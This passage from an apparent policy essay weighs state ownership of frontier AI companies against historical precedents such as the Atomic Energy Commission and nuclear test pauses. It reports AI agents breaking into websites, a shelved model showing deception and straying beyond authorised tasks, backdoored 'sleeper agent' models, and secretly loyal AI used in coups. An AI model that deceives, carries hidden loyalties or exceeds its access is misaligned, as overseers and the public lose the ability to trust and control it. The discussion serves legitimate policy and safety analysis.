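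Trump's February order is weak evidence that the government can give up a valuable model, because he gave it up over who controlled its use and the separation was brief. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using Mythos. By June the NSA was reportedly using it to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Commerce Department's export controls that month did not require any American agency to give up the covered models. Officials may be much more willing to keep a powerful model from others than to stop using it themselves.

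### How a race between states works

A government may also keep going because it expects a rival to. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that governments have a reason not to race if they believe superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A rival about to lose would have a strong reason to attack first. Racing also leaves both sides less time for safety, so the winner may lose control of what it has built.

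Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. Many people instead picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing no matter what the other does. The table gives illustrative values for one country, where w is what it gains by racing alone.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
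|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | w | 1 |

If w is 4, racing is always better, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If w is 2, because winning alone brings a serious risk of war or loss of control, the country does best by copying its rival. Suppose it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth wp + (1 − p), so holding back is better when

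p > 1/(4 − w).

If w is 2, the country needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will stop. If w is 2.5, it needs to be more than 67% confident, and if w is 3 or more, no amount of confidence is enough. Inspections can raise that confidence, p, but w depends on what the country's leaders believe about the technology. Hegseth's memo suggests that he thinks w is high.

Evidence that AI is accelerating could therefore have the opposite effect to the one supporters of merging want. A president who sees a chart showing that AI now does most of the research could conclude that the danger is growing, which lowers w, but could also conclude that victory is close, which raises w. A government could receive the evidence promptly, understand it and still order the project to speed up.

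*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that fear of sabotage will hold countries back. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival seeking dominance would first spy on the project, then secretly disrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the computing centres or their power supply. Knowing this, neither side would try for a monopoly. The paper opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it expects that China would try to stop the project.

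Sabotage by a rival could make even an eager state owner stop, but relying on it is dangerous. The rival would have to detect the crucial work in time, even though AI research looks much the same from outside whether or not it is speeding up. A rival that guessed wrong might bomb a computing centre for no reason. A single government project would also look more like a bid for dominance than several companies selling chatbots would.

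### Whether only governments can agree to a halt

Supporters of a larger state role have a good reply to the race argument. If only a mutual halt is safe, governments have to negotiate it, because companies cannot sign a treaty with China, send inspectors there or offer trade concessions in return for a pause.

An agreement to pause would be difficult to negotiate. Anthropic acknowledged in its June report that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever carried on secretly could take the lead. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, adds that China is determined to erase America's advantage in computing and is unlikely to join. He also argues that a pause could not be enforced without monitoring the companies that design and make AI chips.

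None of this requires governments to own AI companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants, and each member state must make its companies comply. An AI treaty could work the same way, provided domestic law let the government halt training.

The United States and China have begun talks on AI without either government nationalizing its leading companies. A dialogue on frontier AI was under consideration at a presidential summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Cairo Review. In September, when Trump hosted President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel, which could be valuable if an AI system escaped and one country mistook its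 actions for an attack by the other.

The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

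These contacts show that both governments see some shared danger. But an incident channel and a promise about military decisions don't limit which AI systems either side can train, and neither government has publicly offered to slow down if the other does.

### The Manhattan Project after 1944

The Manhattan Project is the best-known example of a state project that did not stop. The United States started it largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

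The project continued at full speed. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the first test took place on 16 July. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 because he saw no further reason for the work. Hardly anyone followed him. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. In July 1945, 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms and had refused them, but it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

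A government that has spent about $2 billion on a weapon and employed more than 100,000 people to make it, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project, can easily find a second reason to finish. An AI project begun to beat China might likewise continue after China had fallen behind. The war with Japan makes the Manhattan Project a less clear-cut example, though, because officials had discussed Japanese targets as early as 1943 and in 1945 expected an invasion to kill a great many people.

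The scientists' news from Germany was also about whether the bomb was still needed, whereas evidence of accelerating AI might show that the project endangered its own country. The Manhattan Project did have one scare of that sort in 1942, when some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. Calculations showed that the air would not ignite, so his limit was never tested. AI researchers have no comparable calculation, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe are often thousands of times higher than Compton's limit.

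### The pauses of 1958 and 1969

The American government has also stopped weapons work that it owned outright. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped by early November, and the pause lasted almost three years.

Eisenhower acted against the wishes of many people who built the weapons. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission until that summer, opposed a test ban. But Eisenhower had recently set up a scientific advisory committee in the White House, and it told him that a ban would favour the United States, which was ahead. This advice allowed him to challenge the commission's technical claims. A president whose government owned an AI project would need similar advisers outside the project.

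The pause also had weaknesses that an AI pause would share. The United States rushed through 37 tests in the seven weeks before it began. During the pause, the weapons laboratories went on designing bombs, and Los Alamos secretly carried out small experiments whose nuclear yield was too low to count as a test. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. AI companies could similarly train several models just before a deadline, or divide a large run into smaller ones that the rules did not cover.

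Large nuclear tests were easy to detect because they spread radioactive dust and shook the ground, so a government could stop testing with some confidence that it would notice if its rival continued. The 1958 pause in testing is good evidence that a government that owns a technology will stop when it is ahead, it can check on the other side, and the public is frightened, as people then were of fallout.

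President Nixon went further in November 1969 and gave up biological weapons without waiting for any other country. He restricted the programme to defensive research and ordered its stocks destroyed, although the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the capability. But he gave up little that he wanted, because germs were slow and unpredictable weapons, the United States already had nuclear ones, and poorer countries might have learned from a working American programme how to make a cheap means of mass killing.

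His decision shows that a state can abandon a dangerous technology on its own when it sees little military value in it. The US government sees large military value in AI, so this precedent is less encouraging than the 1958 one. His decision also led to a 1972 treaty with no inspections, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

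Private companies have made some sacrifices too. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

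OpenAI withheld a finished product because of its own safety tests, despite heavy competition, which the commercial motive was supposed to prevent. The sacrifice was limited, because a model that deceives its users is also a poor product and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a release also would not by itself stop a company from using the model for research.

Anthropic's decision to delay until January the first stage of training its next model comes closer to the kind of stop discussed here. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve security and alignment. He has also said that leading gives Anthropic more influence over competitors' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. A safety-minded company can therefore persuade itself to stay ahead, much as a government can.

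The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only about one day for every two to three weeks of waiting. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors had made no promise to wait. The company showed that it would accept a short delay before anything had gone wrong, but not that it would give up its lead. Neither the 1958 pause nor the June export controls required the government's own AI users to accept such a delay.

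A national owner could make the delay more effective by stopping every American company at once and halting the smaller experiments too. It would then face the same problem as Eisenhower, whose pause in nuclear testing lasted only while the Soviet Union kept to it. The United States resumed testing within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion that broke the pause.

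## What outside scrutiny would be lost?

A state owner that carried on despite a warning might also be able to keep the warning secret. Many of the people who now catch AI companies' mistakes work outside those companies. In July 2026 Hugging Face told the public about the break-in five days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. Another company's complaint led to the export controls on Anthropic's models, and newspaper reporters revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings.

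If one body owned the technology, ran it and judged its safety, fewer people could scrutinise it from outside. The managers and the safety officials would have the same boss, and most experts would depend on the project for jobs or funding. A government can also classify records and claim immunity from lawsuits, which a private company cannot do for itself. Even honest officials are poor judges of whether they were wrong to approve a project. The United States ran its nuclear programme roughly this way from 1946 to 1974.

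### How the Atomic Energy Commission judged its own work

The 1946 law that created the Atomic Energy Commission gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. The commission owned the plants, laboratories and nuclear fuel, and made the material for bombs. Information about weapons and nuclear material was "born secret", so the law restricted it from the moment anyone produced it until the commission released it.

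In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build reactors, using fuel that the government still owned. It told the Atomic Energy Commission to promote the new industry and to protect the public from it. The commission also continued its weapons work. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in their official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, that a single agency could not reconcile these duties. One commissioner, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that the great danger was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill nuclear power at birth.

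The conflict came into the open in 1956, when a group of power companies wanted to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of outside experts reported privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The commission had not yet approved the reactor, but its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

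The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the panel's doubts at a hearing. The congressional committee that oversaw the commission asked for the panel's report, but the commission would share it only if the committee kept it confidential, and the committee refused. Michigan's governor also asked for a copy and did not receive one. The commissioners then approved construction three to one, with Murray opposed, on the condition that the companies settle the safety questions before running the reactor. In 1966, part of the reactor's fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, though nobody was hurt.

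Because Murray had spoken up, Congress was able to respond in 1957 by making the panel's reports public and requiring a hearing on every reactor application. An AI project under a single director would have no dissenting commissioner with a vote and a right to testify.

The commission held back another warning in 1971. Its researchers had tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor core, and about 90% of the water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model differed greatly from a real reactor, so the test was worrying but inconclusive. The commission tried to keep the result from the public, and even from its congressional committee, while its staff worked on an answer. At the time, power companies were demanding faster licences and the commission was asking President Nixon to support a new type of reactor.

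When the news became public, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an independent group, attacked the commission's hurried new rules. Scientists at the commission's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. After 135 days of hearings, the commission made a few small but important changes. Evidence that AI is accelerating is likely to be just as ambiguous, which would give officials a respectable reason to withhold that evidence until they could explain it.

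Walker and Wellock credit the commission with regulating conscientiously and with imposing some safety requirements against the industry's wishes. But by hiding its doubts, the commission made even its sound decisions hard to trust.

### What it withheld about fallout

The commission's secrecy about radiation began before its bomb tests in Nevada. A 1947 memo ordered staff to classify documents about experiments on people that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). The memo became public 47 years later, when the presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments investigated the experiments. Its *ACHRE Report* concluded that officials had kept information secret to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits, while publicly saying that only national security could justify secrecy.

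Between 1951 and 1962 the US government exploded more than 100 atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. After two tests in 1953, about 1,420 ewes and 2,970 lambs died in Utah, out of flocks totalling 11,710 sheep. The Atomic Energy Commission blamed the deaths on bad weather and a lack of forage. In 1980 a House subcommittee concluded that the commission had suppressed evidence pointing to fallout. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests* cited a report that the sheep's owners had lost a lawsuit largely because the commission had classified the relevant information. The judge in that case ruled in 1982 that the government had deceived him, but an appeals court overturned his ruling.

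Fallout could spoil Kodak's film, but the camera company was better placed to protect itself because it had Geiger counters and lawyers. In January 1951, after a snowstorm in Rochester, New York, its counters showed 25 times the normal radiation. According to IEER, a research group that studies nuclear weapons and energy, Kodak threatened to sue, and the commission agreed to give the company advance information about tests. The commission was less open with families near the test site. A trial court later found that officials had decided not to test milk there "in order to avoid arousing public concern".

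Kodak's discovery did little to help anyone else, because the company accepted private warnings. Hugging Face could have made a similar deal with OpenAI in 2026 but went public instead. A company might find it harder to go public if the agents that attacked it belonged to a secret government project.

### Why Congress split the commission

After the 1956 dispute, congressional staff considered separating promotion from regulation but decided against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit experts. If a government AI project hired most of the leading researchers, an independent regulator set up later would have the same problem.

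By the early 1970s the commission had lost much of its credibility, and critics compared its double role to a fox guarding a henhouse. Two scientists at a laboratory it funded had publicly accused it of allowing too much radiation, although most specialists thought the two greatly exaggerated the danger. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the commission had made "a mockery" of a new environmental law.

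The energy crisis of 1973–74 gave the final push to split the commission. Nixon wanted a new agency that could focus on licensing reactors, and presumably do it faster. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the commission's two successors opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian reactor safety, and another agency took over research and weapons.

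The regulator still made mistakes after the separation. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power plant and about half of a reactor's core melted. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson.

### The weapons sites that oversaw themselves

The 1974 law left the nuclear weapons sites under the agency that ran them, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. No independent body within the executive branch had ever supervised their safety. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009) describes how Cold War urgency justified secrecy and putting production ahead of safety.

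Officials at the plutonium plant in Richland, Washington, had faced that choice in 1948. Some of them were worried about radioactive contamination, but the country had few atomic bombs and wanted more. Like the managers who launched Challenger, the officials wanted proof of danger before they would stop. A committee found "no scientific evidence" that another six weeks of production would be an unwarranted hazard, according to The Harvard Crimson's *US failed to reveal radiation hazards* (1989).

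In December 1949, operators at the same site deliberately released roughly 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in a secret experiment. The public learned about it in 1986. The accident at the privately owned Three Mile Island plant released less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine. It made headlines within days, and the regulator soon imposed new safety rules on the whole industry.

In 1988, after the Chernobyl disaster and revelations about pollution at nuclear weapons sites, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Some policymakers feared that a full regulator could cause "unilateral disarmament" by delaying weapons production. Congress therefore gave the board's five experts the power to investigate, issue subpoenas and publish recommendations, but not to order work to stop. The energy secretary must answer each recommendation in writing.

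This arrangement worked better than it sounds. In the board's first 20 years, energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation it made. The board also publishes weekly reports by its resident inspectors, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. An AI project could publish similar inspection reports with the most sensitive details removed.

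But the board has since become much weaker. It needs three members for a quorum, and since October 2025 it has had only one, Patricia Lee. She could still complain in public, and in July 2026 she told Congress that the department had explicitly refused eight requests for access in six months, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026). Without access, the board could not review the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas from stray current. The law entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access", but a government can weaken its own watchdog without repealing the law, by leaving seats empty and ignoring requests.

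### Classification, state secrets and immunity

President Obama's 2009 order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Anthropic could therefore publish its own measurements of accelerating research in June 2026. If the government owned the company, officials could classify those measurements, and an employee who gave them to a reporter could go to prison. Officials could also classify work that a private company did for a joint project with the government. Having a government director on a company's board would not, by itself, let officials classify the company's records.

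The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But the radiation committee found that agencies had kept secrets for public relations reasons even after a 1951 order limited classification to national security. Officials could classify evidence of AI acceleration without breaking the rules, because figures showing how fast an American project was improving would be useful to China.

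The state-secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in 1953, after three widows sued over the crash of a bomber carrying secret equipment. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report, and the Court accepted this without reading it. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures and appeared to contain no technical secrets about the equipment. The government can also use the privilege in lawsuits between private parties, so it could already keep some evidence about AI companies' defence work out of court.

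Sovereign immunity means that people can sue the government only where Congress allows it. Congress generally allows suits for negligence, but not over officials' policy choices. In *Allen v. United States*, nearly 1,200 people sued over about 500 deaths and injuries that they blamed on nuclear fallout. A trial judge decided 23 test cases and found the government liable in nine. In 1987, the Tenth Circuit reversed all nine, ruling that the government was immune even if it had been negligent. An official's decision to continue a training run despite a warning would probably count as a policy choice too.

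Regulators have the same immunity, but people injured by a private company they supervise can still sue the company. In a joint project, whether people could sue the company would depend on Congress. In 1984 Congress made the government the only defendant in lawsuits against contractors over atomic tests, and courts then dismissed claims because the government was immune. But in *McKay v. United States* (1983), the Tenth Circuit ruled that the government and two contractors could be liable for contaminated land near the Rocky Flats plant.

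Immunity can also protect the federal government from the states. Ohio sued the Energy Department over pollution from a uranium plant at Fernald, and in 1992 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the state could not fine the department for past violations. Courts could still order the department to obey the law and fine it if it refused. Later that year, Congress gave up part of this immunity by letting states fine federal sites for breaking hazardous waste laws.

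Congress could allow people to sue a state-owned AI company. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, can be sued for much of its commercial work because Congress wrote that into its founding law. Congress might be reluctant to do the same for an AI company that also worked for the armed forces.

### What would happen to today's checks

The table assumes that a state-owned company would do its most advanced work in secret, and that in a joint project the companies would stay privately owned but do some secret work for the government.

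| Outside check | Government ownership | Joint project | State director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluations | Officials decide what evaluators may publish | Officials control reports on the secret work | Little change |
| Securities disclosure | Ends with private shareholding, unless Congress keeps it | Continues, without secret details | Continues |
| Lawsuits by states and users | Immunity could block many | Possible, unless Congress protects the companies | Continue |
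| EU investigations | Cover models sold in Europe, but not purely military ones | Same, with secret work harder to examine | Continue |
| Whistleblowers | May take secrets to approved officials, but not to reporters | Same for secret work | Keep their present protections |
| The press | Can request public records, but sources risk prison | Harder to report on the secret work | Little change |
| Rival companies | None in the US if the state owns them all | Fewer independent critics if all take part | Remain |

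Lawsuits can force companies to produce documents and witnesses. Elon Musk, who owns a competitor, sued OpenAI, and the case made public a deposition by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. He described a 52-page memo he had written for board members in 2023, criticising Sam Altman's honesty. Outsiders learned of this warning about two years after he wrote it. If similar testimony concerned a secret government project, officials could try to keep it out of court.

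Securities law is less useful for safety, because it makes companies disclose what matters to investors, who might welcome a rapid acceleration. But a listed company that lied about a serious danger could face shareholder lawsuits and an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission. This check could continue under government ownership, since Congress requires the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority to file reports with the commission.

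The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A state-owned American company that sold models in the EU for other uses would still have to follow the Act, but any investigation would become a dispute with the US government. The government might withhold documents that a private company would hand over to protect its sales.

A state director would leave most outside checks in place. The main risk is that officials would become reluctant to investigate a company with a colleague on its board. That risk would be greater if the government also owned shares, because bad news would then cost it money.

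### The secrets that companies keep

Defenders of public ownership can fairly say that private companies are secretive too. Volkswagen hid its cheating from regulators for years, and AI companies can redact their evaluators' reports. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. It dropped the threat within days of Vox reporting it.

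A government also has checks that companies lack. Inspectors general investigate agencies from within, the Government Accountability Office audits them, and congressional committees can demand their records. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request documents, covers companies that the federal government controls, though it exempts classified information. Voters can also remove a government, a power most people don't have over Anthropic's leadership.

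These checks eventually exposed much of what the Atomic Energy Commission had hidden, but the House subcommittee's findings about the sheep came 27 years after the animals died. The commission's main overseers in Congress were also keen on nuclear power and often pressed it to build reactors faster. A committee that wanted to beat China in AI might be equally forgiving of the AI companies it oversaw.

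Inspectors general depend partly on the president they are supposed to check. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Elections are slower still, and voters cannot punish officials for ignoring a warning the voters never heard about.

When a government regulates an AI company it doesn't own, courts, investors, reporters and competitors can watch the company, while auditors and Congress watch the regulator. Public ownership would let auditors and Congress watch the company too, but it would weaken many of the other checks.

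### How outsiders could learn of an ignored warning

If a government still gave one organization both the evidence that AI is accelerating and the power to stop it, it would need an independent safety body whose members did not work for the project or depend on its budget. The weapons board's recent troubles suggest some rules for such a body. Members should stay in office until their successors arrive, which the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 prevents in most cases at the weapons board, according to GAO. A court should be able to enforce the body's right to documents, and inspectors should be able to keep working when the body lacks a quorum.

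Every serious warning should go to this body and to GAO at the same time as to the project's director, so that a manager could not bury it. The director should have to answer in writing within days. Cleared members of Congress from both parties should receive the warning and the answer, and staff should be free to tell them if either was misleading.

The public would also need some information, so the safety body could publish a short notice giving the date of each serious warning and whether work had continued, without revealing how the model worked. The full record could become public after a year or two unless a panel outside the project found a specific reason to keep it secret. The radiation committee found that agencies had often failed to keep records good enough for a later accounting, so the law would have to require the project to preserve its test results and the reasons for its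 decisions.

Even a brief notice could reveal to China that the American project had made a breakthrough, so officials would press for exceptions, sometimes with good reason. The safety body, rather than the project's director, should decide whether to delay a notice, and each delay should expire after a few weeks unless the body renews it.

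## How far would merging concentrate power?

An independent safety body is useful only if the person in charge of an AI project can't dismiss or ignore it. If the US government owned the project, that person would ultimately be the president, who also commands the armed forces.

### How a power to stop becomes a power to steer

An owner that can halt a model can also run it, retrain it and decide who uses it, because the owner controls the weights, computers and staff. A regulator starts with less power, since it can forbid a training run without having a copy of the model, and halting a model doesn't enable the regulator to use it.

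But an official who can refuse permission can also set conditions for granting it. The Commerce Department lifted its June export controls after Anthropic added safeguards, and the administration used its golden share in US Steel to keep a plant running. Asking for safeguards was reasonable, but an official could use the same power to make unrelated demands.

The longer a company would have to wait for a court, the more an official can demand from it. A company with annual revenue of $47 billion, roughly Anthropic's level in May, takes in about $130 million a day. An official who could block all its sales for 30 days could threaten almost $4 billion of revenue. If a court had to confirm the order within three days, the threat would shrink to less than $400 million.

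A law can separate the right to stop an AI company from the right to direct it, but only if it is written to do so. It could list the dangers that justify a halt, treat every company alike, ban conditions unrelated to those dangers, and give the regulator no right to use the models. These rules would do little to restrain a government that owned the company, because it could get the staff to follow instructions without threatening a halt.

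### One Western project or several

In *Should there be just one western AGI project*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought compared how several competing projects and a single project, the most concentrated arrangement, would affect racing, security and power. A government could create a single project by merging the companies or by closing all but one.

A single project would have no Western competitors to outrun, which could reduce the pressure to rush. Hadshar and Davidson thought this benefit was smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation could slow companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety if companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, or win customers by selling safer products.

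Merging could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling American computing power might increase the country's lead and give it more time to pause later. But bureaucracy could cancel out the gain, and China might pool its own resources or try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A project that the government had created to beat China would also be politically harder to pause.

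A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security, but it would also attract more serious attacks. In the online discussion of the paper, one participant illustrated the case for a single project with invented numbers. Spies might have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model, but only a 33% chance at each of three companies because they would have to divide their efforts. The chance that at least one company loses its model would then be 70%. One of the paper's authors replied that what matters is whether each project is secure enough, and expected that the US government could protect two to five projects to a high standard.

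Hadshar and Davidson were more confident that merging would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any company has now, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to detect its abuses and a reason to expose them. Without competitors, it would be under less pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because the president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Laws could require the project to sell access to its models or ban it from lobbying, but a later government could repeal them.

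They concluded that it was very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, but tentatively guessed that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power.

That guess depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control, a risk they put below 10%. Suppose a single project would cut that risk by a fifth. If the risk starts at 10%, the project removes two percentage points, so it would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of an equally bad dictatorship by more than two points. If the risk starts at 50%, the project removes ten points, which could justify a much larger increase in the risk of dictatorship.

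Several critics in the discussion were more worried about losing control of AI. One wanted fewer projects because each was another chance of disaster. Another said the paper had missed the most important effect of centralizing, a massive slowdown in progress.

The authors replied that having more projects raises the chance that one finds a reliable way to make AI safe and shares it. The critic who wanted fewer projects was less hopeful about competition, because companies had since released models that blatantly lied, and customers, including the critic, had used them anyway. One author also became more worried about racing, and later guessed that two projects were better than either one or six.

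If each project carries an independent 5% risk of disaster, going from five projects to two cuts the combined risk from 23% to 10%. That is almost three-quarters of the reduction from merging all five into one, and it leaves two projects competing. But a single project that made five equally dangerous attempts would also carry a 23% risk. A limit on dangerous training runs could therefore reduce the risk more than a merger would.

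### How a small group could seize power with AI

Davidson and Hadshar wrote more about dictatorship in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report with Lukas Finnveden. The report starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do those jobs would remove this check.

South Korea shows how much reluctant soldiers and police can check a leader's power. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Lawmakers got in and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly, which armed robots would not have done unless someone had designed them to.

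Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described three routes to a coup. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey one person. Someone who helps build AI could give it a hidden loyalty, so that it passes its tests and later helps that person take power. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design to overpower everyone else.

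The table shows how each form of state control would probably affect these routes.

| Route | Government ownership | Joint project | State director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | Easier, because the leader can order staff to change the model | Somewhat easier, unless companies can refuse | Little change |
| Hidden loyalty | Harder for a rogue employee, but easier for the project's head | Harder if officials and the company check each other's work | Slightly harder if the director has technical staff |
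| Exclusive access | Easier, because the project need not sell its best models | Easier if the government reserves the best models | Little change while the company has to compete |

Ownership makes the biggest difference to open loyalty. When the Pentagon demanded to use Claude without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic could refuse because it was a separate company. The managers of a state-owned company could resign, but the president could replace them with people who would obey.

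The best argument for some government involvement is the risk that a model is secretly loyal to one person, such as the company's chief executive. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A chief executive might therefore be able to hide a model's loyalty from customers, including the army. Government inspectors with access to the training data would have a better chance of finding it. But if the government owned the only project, the inspectors and the people they inspected might all answer to the person the model was loyal to.

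A government-appointed board director concentrates power the least, unless the government uses the seat to learn about unreleased models and asks the company to reserve them for official use.

All of this is a forecast, because nobody has yet used AI to take over a country and today's systems cannot replace an army. Plotters might also make it easy for the AI to take control for itself. One participant in another online discussion pointed out that they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to supervise it.

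### The power that executives already have

Supporters of public ownership reply that a few people nobody voted for already control AI. Fortune (2025) reported that when Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. At Anthropic and Alphabet, special shares give a small group control even though the public can buy stock.

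Ackerman thinks that keeping these companies private does not keep AI away from military power, because they are already embedding themselves in the security state. The companies' mistakes can also affect the government directly. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Görgen complained that the White House Accord, signed a few days later, let the same companies police themselves with the president's endorsement.

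In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains how a company could become more powerful than a state. People will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against other AI, as they already do to find and repair weaknesses in software. The leading companies are now only a few months apart, so a customer who distrusts one can use another. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability.

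A company with a three-month lead would have AI twice as capable as its rivals' if capability doubles every three months, eight times as capable if it doubles every month, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks or so. The police and army might then depend completely on one company. Cotra also thinks the company could keep its best AI to itself and quickly develop weapons that threatened the US military.

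Cotra would make companies sell any model they use internally, and train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Someone outside the company would have to check that it did both. Mandatory sales would prevent exclusive access, but they could also give criminals a dangerous model the company had wanted to hold back. A company could avoid that risk and still comply by neither selling the model nor using it internally, which would slow recursive self-improvement.

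Cotra doubts that governments can solve the problem by keeping several companies evenly matched, because a closer race leaves less time for safety and that balance is hard to achieve. One reader replied that partial or full nationalization was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The reader thought nationalization would also concentrate power, because the executive branch would then decide how the most advanced models should behave.

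Elected officials have a better claim than executives to decide how a country uses powerful AI, because voters can remove them. But a president already has an army, police and prosecutors, while a company has to build or win over such forces. If AI progresses at roughly its present speed, governments can still restrain the companies, and merging them would concentrate power more than keeping them separate. But if one company suddenly pulled far ahead, leaving it alone could be as dangerous as merging it with the government.

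But executives can lose power without anyone else gaining all of it. A ban on secretly loyal models would take a power away from executives without giving it to the president. A rule that no company may use a much more capable model until outsiders have tested it would do the same. Government ownership would transfer both powers to the state.

### Fixed terms after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Many designs for an AI authority rely on officials whom the president cannot easily dismiss. In March 2025 President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled a 1935 precedent that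 had protected such officials.

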